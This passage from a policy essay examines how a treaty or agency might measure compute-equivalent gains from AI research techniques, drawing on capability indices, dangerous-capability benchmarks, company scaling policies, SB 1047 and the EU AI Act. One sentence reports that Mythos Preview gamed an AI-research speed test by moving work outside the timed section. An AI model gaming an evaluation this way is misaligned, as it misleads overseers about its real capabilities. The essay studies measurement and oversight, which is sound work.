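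To look for acceleration, Anthropic fitted one straight line to the models before a breakpoint and another to the models after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. It repeated this with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, so whether progress appears to have doubled depends on the breakpoint. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, progress rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the break at Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks later, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4. Moving the break from one to the other hardly changes the earlier slope but more than doubles the later one, because the later slope is based on so few models.

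Ho and colleagues, whose two-line method Anthropic adapted, had already tested it on artificial data with no acceleration. On average, it falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time. They recommend using it to flag cases for a closer look, not as proof.

Anthropic checked its index by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also recalculated the index as it would have stood at each earlier release, to see whether every new model had looked like a break from the trend at the time. Even so, most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few could measure its score precisely. Anthropic said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker. It used the benchmarks it already tracked and acknowledged that doing so was also a choice.

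The published error bars don't capture how much the index would change if someone else had chosen the benchmarks. Anthropic made them by recalculating the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks it had chosen, so they only reflect the effect of leaving some of those out.

The index also couldn't show why progress had sped up. Anthropic attributed the gains to human research based on interviews with the people involved, and admitted that this was the evidence it could least substantiate publicly.

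Later system cards keep the method but use it differently. The July card for Claude Opus 5 still mentions the slope ratios. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly compares new models with a single line fitted to the record-setting models before Mythos Preview. According to both cards, each update adds data and recalculates every score, so the scores of older models change too.

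| Model | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4), 67 benchmarks | 159.5 (156.3 to 165.5), 97 benchmarks |
| Claude Opus 5 | 162.1 (158.0 to 167.3), 40 benchmarks | 160.7 (157.4 to 167.1), 64 benchmarks |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | | 162.0 (158.2 to 169.0), 46 benchmarks |

Recalculation lowered Mythos 5's score by 1.8 points in two months, although the model itself had not changed. That drop is most of the 2.5-point gap between two model generations, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, in September. Anthropic is right that such shifts are well within the error bars, but the interval for Mythos 5.1 is almost 11 points wide, equal to about eight months of progress at the rate before Mythos Preview.

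People have drawn different conclusions from similar data. In September Anthropic read the jump as "a one-time event" that lifted the trend line without making it steeper. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, has a newer chart of the index that includes later models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew that chart separately for the public models, the Opus models and the largest model available at each time. dprkay thinks the newer data rule out a jump alone but fit a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one.

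nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that has continued into 2026, finds a doubling of Anthropic's slope in the public index as well, in late 2025. OpenAI's slope had doubled in the same way in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. On this reading, Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later, and nothing about the index requires AI to have accelerated the research.

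Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz, reviewing the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), disputes Anthropic's decision on the AI-research threshold and considers such decisions ultimately a matter of "vibes". METR's judgement of the new model relied on much narrower evidence than an index. METR (2026) considered the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, mainly because of information from Anthropic and the model's performance on one task, a constrained contest in training a small language model quickly.

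In one respect, an agency would have an easier task than Anthropic, because it would compare two models it had trained itself under controlled conditions. Anthropic had to find a change in the slope of a trend line through a handful of releases. But the choice of tests would matter just as much for an agency, and so would whether the tests were kept private. Private tests are less likely to leak into training data, but rival governments are unlikely to accept a ruling based on tests that only one of them has seen.

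### What the drafters would have to write down

The first step is to choose the tasks. A sensible way to do this is to train the baseline at the reference scale and again at *k* times that compute, where *k* is the gain threshold, and keep the tests on which the second model's score is higher by clearly more than the noise. This removes tests on which both models score near chance or near the maximum. It also removes most of the tasks that worry people, such as long research projects, because no small model can do them. The drafters should accept this limitation openly, since a general suite can't avoid it.

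Whoever chooses the yardstick should set its weights by subject before anyone tests a technique. Weighting by the number of benchmarks is a poor substitute. Ho and colleagues note that if someone splits a benchmark into two similar halves and enters both, their index in effect gives it double weight, although the questions are the same. Fixing a total weight for each subject, such as mathematics or programming, would prevent this however many tests the subject contains.

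Prompts, tools and the software around the model have to be identical for the baseline and the new technique, or equally well suited to each. Adapting the setup to each is fairer to unusual designs that do badly on a standard one, but then the rule has to limit how much work goes into adapting it. It could, for example, give both models the same number of trial runs and engineering hours, using practice tasks that don't count towards the score.

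The rule also needs to set a numerical thinking budget, such as a maximum number of tokens per task. A single low budget would hide much of the gain from reasoning training, while a high one would make every evaluation expensive. Testing at two budgets and reporting a CEG for each would show how much the gain depends on thinking time, but the rule would still have to specify which budget counts.

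Finally, the rule needs a schedule for replacing saturated tests, because models can score almost the same on a saturated test even when their abilities differ a lot. For example, one task in Anthropic's July card asks a model to speed up the training of a small language model. On the easy version, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 achieved speedups of 68.5× and 69.6×. Anthropic then added a harder version that starts from already optimised code, and on that Opus 5 reached 14.2× and Mythos 5 only 8.4×.

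New tests should overlap with old ones for a while, with the baseline and several other models scored on both, so that the index has enough shared results to place the new tests on the old scale. Epoch AI keeps saturated benchmarks such as GSM8K and MMLU in its index because they extend the record back to older models. These benchmarks would also suit an agency that works with small models, many of which still score poorly on them.

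Each replacement will shift the old scores a little, as it did for Mythos 5. An agency could recalculate its index once a year, publish that version, and use it to judge every technique that year. A technique that passed in July would then not become restricted in September because of someone else's test results.

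## Using dangerous-capability tests as the yardstick

A rule that uses a general yardstick restricts any technique that makes models much better overall, even if it mainly improves translation or medical advice. If the rule exists to prevent certain harms, such as cyberattacks, drafters could measure only the abilities that lead to those harms and leave other progress unrestricted.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the American think tank CSIS, says these tests measure what a model can enable a person to do or, in some cases, can do itself. A model's inclination to misbehave is a separate matter. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured it and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and its general capability. For a research rule, evaluators should test versions of both models being compared without refusal training, as Anthropic does in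 many of its biology tests. Otherwise, a technique that only made a model refuse more requests would seem to have a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) below 1.

However, a test of ability can't separate harmful uses from good ones. Finding flaws in software helps defenders too, so a rule based on a hacking test would also slow some research that makes computers safer.

### The main kinds of test

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), draws on tests of more than 30 models and describes most of the methods in use.

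The simplest cyber tests are questions about security. In "capture the flag" challenges, a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Cyber ranges are harder because the model must work through a whole simulated network by itself. In biology, evaluators ask models questions, grade written laboratory protocols, and run trials in which some people work with a model and others without one. Tests of autonomous work include software tasks, sorted by how long a human expert would need, and simplified tests of whether a model can copy itself to other computers. AI research tasks include speeding up training code and improving small models.

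Only tests that a computer can score are practical for calculating a CEG, because evaluators have to repeat them on several sizes of the baseline. Anthropic's April 2026 trial of protocol writing relied on people, and results like its would be close to useless for building a reference curve. Biologists with doctorates had up to 16 hours each to write a protocol, and graders counted the errors that would guarantee failure. The average was 5.6 errors with Claude Opus 4.5, 6.6 with the newer Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 may not really have been worse than its predecessor, because each group had only 10 to 12 people and the Opus 4.5 group had an extra day.

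### Why AI research ability is special

A model that is good at hacking can do damage when someone uses it to hack, but one that is good at AI research can help build a better model, which may then be better at hacking, biology and AI research. Anyone writing a rule to stop runaway progress therefore has a reason to measure AI research ability, even if they measure no other.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a loop could work. Many copies of an automated researcher could run in parallel, day and night, and each improvement they found would make the next generation more capable. Destructive abilities could then arrive before the defences against them. Chan and colleagues expect compute shortages and the difficulty of fitting AI into real work to dampen the effect, though they think at least some speed-up is plausible. Anthropic's policy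 lists AI among the domains where much faster research could threaten international security, and the company wants its threshold to trigger early in such a loop.

Scores on some of the available tests have no fixed maximum, which is useful. On Anthropic's task of speeding up the training of a small language model, Opus 4.5 averaged a 16.5× speedup, Opus 4.6 averaged 34× and Mythos Preview averaged 52×. But as with ARC-AGI-3, the results depend partly on the software around the model. On a task of optimising low-level chip code, Opus 4.6 reached a speedup of 190× with the standard software and 427× with an experimental version, which was more than Mythos Preview's 399×. Mythos Preview also cheated in some runs of the training task by moving work outside the part of the program that the evaluators timed, and Anthropic discarded those runs.

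The tests also cover only part of a researcher's job. Chan and colleagues note that the tests mostly concern software engineering and neglect choosing what to investigate. One external group gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The group cautioned that the problem was unusually well defined and easy to check. Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's experience to judge that Mythos Preview could not replace its researchers.

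A gain on research tasks also doesn't translate directly into faster research. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of overall progress, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. It calculated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times as much help. A technique with a large CEG on research tasks could therefore add little to the runaway progress that drafters fear.

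### Epoch AI's study of Mythos Preview

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) is a careful attempt to measure one dangerous ability across many models. Anthropic had announced a leap in Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of tests.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, using a modified version of the item response model behind its general index, and plotted the scores over time. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

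The sceptics' comparison was partly misleading because some of the results they cited came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others came from benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. The gap between the two models became clear on newer, harder tests of exploiting flaws.

The evidence on finding flaws is much weaker, because there was no unsaturated public benchmark. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws recorded for 21 organisations, and the total exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic's programme for securing important software offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so people may have found more flaws because they searched more. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier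 models were already very good at finding flaws.

A yardstick described only as "cyber ability" would thus be ambiguous. UK AISI ran into a similar problem when it measured how far GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, trailed the leading models. It put the gap at 4 to 7 months, because GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on long cyber ranges.

#### From months to a compute multiple

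Being 7 months ahead of trend does not correspond to any particular CEG. The trend relates scores to dates, and scores rise over time because developers use more compute, find better methods and train more on hacking tasks.

A rough conversion from months to compute depends heavily on the assumed growth rates. Suppose the compute used for the largest training runs grows 4× a year and better methods make each unit of compute worth 3× as much every year, for a combined increase of 12× a year. At that rate, seven months is equivalent to 12^(7/12), or about 4.3×, and the interval of 3 to 13 months becomes roughly 1.9× to 15×. If methods improve 10× a year instead, the central figure is about 8.6×. All of these figures would describe the whole model, including any extra compute that Anthropic spent on it, rather than the gain from any single technique.

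To calculate a proper CEG, evaluators would need a reference curve of cyber scores from models built with one fixed recipe and tested the same way. Epoch AI's data can't provide this, since the models come from different recipes and developers rarely publish the compute behind their newest ones. The test setup also varies, because most of the benchmarks give a model one try at each task but one of Anthropic's allows eight. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent try has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight, so a change in the number of tries can look like a large improvement in ability.

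### Small models score zero

The most serious difficulty for a research rule is that evaluators have to train the models they compare, and models small enough for that will usually fail the most important tests. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks in simulated environments, even Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored 0%, while Mythos Preview scored 29.2%. UK AISI found that on software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, the best models' success rate rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025.

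If both the baseline and the new technique score zero, there is no single level of compute at which the baseline matches the technique, so evaluators can't calculate a CEG. If the rule treats this as no gain, the researcher may publish the technique, and the danger appears only when somebody uses it in a much larger run, when nobody can withdraw it anymore.

Random variation can also hide small improvements. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test with 50 hacking challenges, which is a typical size. If a technique raises a small model's true success rate from 0.1% to 3%, the model will still fail all 50 challenges about a fifth of the time.

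How bad the problem is depends on the task. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *AgentFloor*, tested models with 0.27 billion to 32 billion parameters on tasks that require tools. Small and mid-sized models handled much of the short, routine work, and larger models had the clearest advantage in long-term planning. Special training also helps. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) reports average scores of 20.4%, 32.7% and 48.9% on online research tasks for models with 1 billion, 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. Evaluators could fit a reference curve to scores like those. But online research is much easier than carrying out a cyberattack, and both models in a comparison would need the same special training.

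Giving credit for partial progress also raises scores above zero. ExploitBench, for example, gives credit for up to 16 stages on the way to taking control of a program. Another option is to include easy tasks, but this has limits. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Amazon's model scored above 85% on cybersecurity questions, which leaves little room to measure further gains. On practical challenges, the model progressed mostly on the "easy" and "very easy" ones. An agency would need many tasks of intermediate difficulty to follow a technique from small models to dangerous ones.

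*PACE* (2026) proposes predicting performance on long tasks from a selected set of questions that take little compute to answer and test the same underlying skills, such as planning and writing code. This would suit small models, but the prediction relies on how the two kinds of performance are related in existing models. A technique that helped a model recover from mistakes over many hours might greatly improve its hacking but barely improve its answers to short questions.

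### Saturated and secret tests

The best models quickly outgrow dangerous-capability tests. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes a rush to build harder cyber benchmarks and cites a warning from Stanford University that tests meant to stay difficult for years are saturated in months. Mythos Preview exceeded the top human thresholds on all of Anthropic's automated AI-research tasks, so those tasks could no longer rule out that a model could speed up research.

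An agency that tests only small models largely avoids this problem, but the tests it can use measure skills that the best models have long had.

Secrecy is a problem at every scale. UK AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks because publishing them could help attackers. Private tests are also harder to train for. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a suite of benchmarks it had chosen in advance, some of them private. It put the Chinese model about 8 months behind the leading American ones, while the benchmarks DeepSeek chose had suggested a gap of about 2 months. CAISI's suite was probably the better measure, but China would object to it, as it would to any test that only a rival has seen. Under a treaty, inspectors from several countries would have to share the dangerous material or trust a neutral body to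 hold it.

### A high score may not mean real-world help

Benchmarks measure what a model can do in a digital environment, but many harms also require a person with practical skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help novices with practical work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to teach themselves standard biology tasks. About half could use only ordinary internet sources. The others could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters.

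Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not significant. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%) and tended to get further through the individual steps. Combining results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

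Written exercises can produce very different results. UK AISI found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a related task. A technique could have a high CEG on protocol writing without helping anyone much in a laboratory.

However, the trial doesn't rule out that AI helps. So few people finished that it could have detected only a very large effect. If 6.6% succeed without AI, reliably detecting a 1.4-fold improvement would take more than 3,000 participants. The models tested are also more than a year old. The gap between tests and harm is probably smaller for hacking or AI research, where most of the work happens on a computer.

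### How far dangerous abilities follow general ability

If dangerous abilities simply rise with general capability, testing for them separately adds little to a broad suite of benchmarks. Ren, Basart and colleagues examined this in *Safetywashing* (2024) for a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. They ranked 26 chat models by that test and by a general score calculated from twelve ordinary benchmarks, then compared the rankings. They also compared scores on the test with training compute for the 21 models whose compute they could estimate.

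| Hazardous knowledge | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Ren and colleagues print these figures with a minus sign because they count more hazardous knowledge as less safety.

Newer studies of mostly ordinary benchmarks also find a strong common factor. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), one factor accounts for 79.4% of the variation in scores among frontier models. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. But it warns that comparing models from very different dates inflates such figures, because a tiny model from 2019 does worse than a large one from 2025 at almost everything.

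That warning is especially important for a research rule because the rule compares two models trained with the same compute, which removes the main reason that scores rise together. Suppose training on hacking exercises has a CEG of 20 on a cyber test and 1 on a general suite. Among models whose compute varies by a factor of a million, the technique would barely affect the correlation between the two tests, yet the general suite would not detect it. Drafters would need to know whether individual techniques improve both scores equally, and none of these studies measures that.

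Individual models do show that abilities can come apart. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 include the following:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% |
| Public software test (SWE-bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Private software test (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
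| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

Anyone who judged DeepSeek only by its science and mathematics scores would have badly overestimated its hacking ability. But the private software test and the abstract puzzles showed a similar gap, so a well-chosen general suite would have revealed much of it. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) likewise found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, scored significantly below the most recent leading models on preliminary cyber tests.

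Mythos Preview may be an example in the other direction, where the cyber index registered a jump that a general index would have missed. *Claude Mythos #3*, by Mowshowitz, reports an analysis by Ramez Naam in which the model broke from the general trend of Anthropic's models but not from the trend across all developers. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputes that the analysis is meaningful.

Developers can also deliberately separate hacking ability from general capability. Beam's developer removed material such as malware and collections of exploits from the training data to limit hacking ability while general training continued. A rule that measures research by gains in hacking ability would therefore have to require training data with enough relevant material. Otherwise, evaluators could test a new technique on filtered data and find little gain, even though another developer could get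 a larger gain by applying it to unfiltered data.

When a technique raises general and dangerous abilities about equally, the general suite works better because it has more questions that small models can answer. A narrow test is worth running for techniques that might raise only one dangerous ability, such as specialised training data or practice environments for hacking.

### The case for restricting general research instead

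Many supporters of research limits would deny that harmless progress can be left alone. Reasoning training first drew attention for its results in mathematics and science, but it also mattered for hacking without having to be aimed at it. UK AISI credits reasoning models and better agent software with part of the recent progress on long tasks. The longest cyber tasks that models could complete grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. An agency that had tried reasoning training on a small model in 2024, using only hacking and biology tests, might well have permitted it. A narrow list of tests also covers only the dangers its drafters have thought of.

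Whether the objection succeeds depends on why different abilities rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations. A single underlying ability may drive them all, so that any research that increases it makes a model better at everything. Or each ability may take separate work, and scores rise together only because developers work on all of them at once. A narrow rule makes much more sense in the second case, because restricting research on hacking would limit models' hacking ability.

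The evidence is mixed on whether abilities take separate work. Epoch AI found a second, smaller pattern in the scores, which it calls "Claudiness", in which Anthropic's models were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) confirms the uneven profile, although the gap in mathematics may be narrowing. Epoch AI considers this pattern weak evidence for separate work, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence. Neither piece of evidence rules out a large component shared across abilities.

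Restricting general research would also delay medical advances, better security tools and much else. Someone worried mainly about cyberattacks might reasonably find that delay unacceptable and prefer a narrow rule, even though it would miss some general techniques. Someone who fears runaway progress would find those omissions much harder to accept, because general improvements also make models better at AI research.

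## Which yardsticks earlier rules and company policies used

No government or company is known to restrict AI research according to how much compute a technique is worth. The closest precedents are company safety policies and laws that used compute or performance to decide when a developer had to test a model or take on legal duties. Their drafters also had to allow for improving algorithms, and most changed or abandoned their first method within three years.

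### Effective compute in Anthropic's policy

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments on catastrophic risk, Anthropic (2023) undertook to test models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold rise in "effective compute", including during training runs. Effective compute is roughly the compute a model would have needed without any improvements to pre-training or fine-tuning techniques. If a developer trains a model on 10²⁴ FLOP with methods that together are equivalent to tripling the compute, its effective compute is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is the same idea as compute-equivalent gain (CEG), but applied to a whole model, including any extra chips used to train it.

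Anthropic gave the loss on a test set as an example of how to track effective compute. This didn't fit the definition well, because the definition included fine-tuning, which barely affects loss on ordinary text. Anthropic also promised to test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools.

The policy also included a safety buffer. Anthropic wanted its tests to give a warning while a model's effective compute was still six times below the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided a warning could grow fourfold before the next test and still be 1.5 times below that level. If the yardstick understated the model's growth by more than 1.5×, the model could become dangerous before anyone tested it again. Reasoning training, with a typical CEG of around 10, would have exceeded that margin several times over, and only the three-monthly tests could have caught the change.

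Anthropic struggled to establish the buffer. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes, it acknowledged that the tests in one domain were not designed to show a 6× margin (Anthropic, 2026). It had relied on observation and rough predictions because it could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques. Anthropic dropped the figure from the second version of the policy, published that month. It also lengthened the calendar interval to six months, because the shorter one had led teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly.

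Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, kept the multiple of four but changed what it was measured on. A model needed full testing if it had gained 4× or more in effective compute on automated tests in "risk-relevant domains". During pre-training, Anthropic planned to track this on a weighted mix of coding, science and other datasets related to the dangers it was worried about. This is a sensible compromise between general loss and a dangerous-capability test, because even a small model gets a meaningful score on such text. But Anthropic gave no weights, called the method an open research question and reserved the right to replace it.

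Version 2.2 still measured improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and the software around a model by elapsed time. Six months' worth of these improvements triggered full testing, and Anthropic said it had no metric to estimate their effect more precisely. This was in May 2025, eight months after reasoning models came on the market. Anthropic had far better data than any treaty agency is likely to have, but it still could not measure post-training on the same scale as pre-training.

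Scheduling tests at fixed intervals, such as every six months, works tolerably well if progress is fairly steady. But elapsed time can't be part of a research threshold, because it doesn't show which technique to restrict.

### From a compute multiple to a rate of progress

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, no longer includes the 4× trigger. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes an extra analysis whenever it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those already analysed, but the policy sets no numerical threshold for that judgement.

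Effective compute now appears only in a footnote to the threshold for automated AI research. One way to meet this threshold is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" double the usual rate of progress in AI's aggregate capabilities, if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The footnote explains that if a normal year brings 3× more compute and 3× better algorithms, the effective scale-up is 9×. A year at double that rate would match two normal years, for a scale-up of about 81× (9 × 9).

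The acceleration in this example could count as 2×, 3× or 10×, depending on what is measured. If compute keeps growing at 3× a year, algorithms have to improve by 27× for combined growth to reach 81×. Since 27 is 3³, algorithms would be advancing at three times their usual pace while overall capability advanced at twice its usual pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes a similar estimate of 2.5 to 3 times. Allowing also for the compute that experiments need and for new ideas getting harder to find, Cotra concludes that AI might have to speed up researchers' own work about tenfold.

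Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the growth of capabilities or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic specified in version 3.1 that it meant the growth of capabilities.

The baseline matters as much as the unit. Earlier versions of the policy estimated that effective compute had grown about 35× a year from 2018 to 2024, which made the doubled rate roughly 1,000× a year. The current footnote uses 9× only as an illustration, but taking it literally would lower the threshold by a factor of about twelve.

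In July Anthropic revised the threshold again to clarify that steady or slowing progress does not meet it, even if progress would be far slower without AI's help. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway, and that a steady trend gives little reason to expect one. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### A threshold of two and an estimate of 1.97

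The events of autumn 2026 tested the new wording. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR had access to a private version of the report, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures, but that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not yet been crossed.

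The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either. In a separate study of Anthropic's research, METR estimated that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this estimate ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4× if models from other companies are included. Lorica also reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, read it as showing that the threshold had been crossed.

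On 9 November, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 concluded that the model did not meet the threshold. The next day, Anthropic reported in a stock-market filing that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the system card was about a single model and the filing was about the direction of the company's research.

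Letting expectations count lets a company act sooner, because a benchmark trend shows an acceleration only after researchers have done the work that caused it. But outsiders can't check an expectation as they can check a test score. Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models from METR's published assessment, saying such details could help competitors, and did not specify in its filing which future models it meant.

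Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a legal limit on the same process in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The legislation would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that improves itself without needing people. Legislators would need a measure of speed that holds up in court, and Anthropic's experience suggests that they shouldn't rely on a single index with a limit of exactly two.

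### OpenAI's shorter interval

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. OpenAI committed to testing models whenever effective compute had more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. At Anthropic's illustrative growth rate of 9× a year, effective compute doubles about every four months and quadruples about every seven and a half, so OpenAI would have tested about twice as often as Anthropic.

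The second trigger was closer to a research rule than anything in Anthropic's policy, because a new technique could set it off without any increase in compute. But OpenAI didn't specify how large an improvement had to be to count as a breakthrough, so the trigger had the same weakness as the adverbs in the draft treaties.

The April 2025 revision ties testing mainly to planned releases. It also treats self-improvement differently. A model reaches the most serious level if it causes a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a generation.

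This measure is easy to understand and needs no reference curve. It also captures post-training, which accounted for much of the difference between those two models. Its weakness is that a company decides what to release and what to call a new generation, so two small steps might count as one generation or two. An agency could define a step in advance as a certain rise in scores on a named set of tests, but that would bring back the problems of choosing a suite.

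### California's similar-performance clause

SB 1047, a California bill that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, came closest to writing compute equivalence into law. It would have required developers of very capable models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, including the ability to shut a model down. Its definition of a "covered model" changed repeatedly:

| Version | Models the bill covered |
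|---|---|
| February 2024, as introduced | Trained on more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024, or likely to perform similarly on commonly used benchmarks |
| May 2024, as the Senate passed it | Trained on more than 10²⁶ operations, or on enough compute to be expected to match a model trained on that amount in 2024 |
| June 2024, as amended in the Assembly | Trained on more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million |
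| August 2024, final text | The same until 2027, plus models fine-tuned from covered ones with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million; a state agency would then reset the compute figures |

The first two versions allowed for better algorithms by holding performance constant. If the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of 3 each year, a model trained in 2027 could match the 2024 standard with about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. If it falls by a factor of 10 each year, 10²³ operations would be enough.

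Start-up investors and open-source developers objected that a standard fixed in 2024 would cover cheaper and cheaper models, until small companies and university groups had to follow rules written for the largest developers. The benchmark test also made it hard for developers to predict whether a model would be covered. In June Wiener accepted amendments that deleted the clause and added the minimum cost of $100 million, which he presented as an assurance that start-ups would be left alone.

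The objection is strong for an ordinary safety law, because the performance of a 2024 model will look modest a few years later and the world may have adapted to whatever risks it posed. For a halt, the growing coverage would be the purpose of the clause, because supporters of a halt want to keep everyone below a fixed level of ability, however little compute that level comes to require. The amended bill would not have done this, because a developer who found a way to match a 10²⁶ model with 10²⁵ operations would have escaped it altogether.

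The clause's second defect, which matters for any research rule, was that it named no benchmarks. The introduced text left the choice to industry practice and standards bodies. If the usual tests were saturated, the clause would also have covered a much weaker model that matched a 10²⁶ model's score of 95%. The introduced text also covered models that fell short on a particular benchmark but were otherwise of similar general capability, so a developer couldn't escape the clause by making a model deliberately bad at one test.

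Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when he said smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. California's later law, SB 53 of 2025, again uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and has no performance clause. It counts the compute spent on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but this measures the amount of post-training, not how much the model improved.

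### The European Union's adjustable benchmarks

The EU's AI Act (2024) places extra duties, such as testing and reporting serious incidents, on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that they do if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act allows this yardstick to be changed without a new law.

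Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend the thresholds, and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators, when technical developments such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware make this necessary. The Commission does so through delegated acts, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the European Union objects. The Commission can also classify an individual model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk, based on criteria that include benchmark results, the model's autonomy and its number of users.

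Unlike SB 1047, the Act compares a model with "the most advanced models", a moving standard, so an old level of performance can drop out of the class as the frontier advances. That suits a law about the risks of the newest systems. A research rule built the same way would gradually permit every restricted technique, because each would look ordinary once the best models had caught up with it. Drafters who want a halt could copy the procedure for revising benchmarks, but they would have to keep the baseline recipe fixed.

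Developers can also argue that their model poses no systemic risk even though it exceeds the compute threshold. A similar right would be useful in a research rule, because the agency will usually test at small scale. A researcher might show that a gain of 2.5× at 10²¹ FLOP shrinks to 1.2× at 10²³. However, the Act offers no precedent for restricting research. It exempts models developed solely for scientific research, and it generally does not cover research and testing before a product reaches the market.

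### Why a ban needs a more precise yardstick

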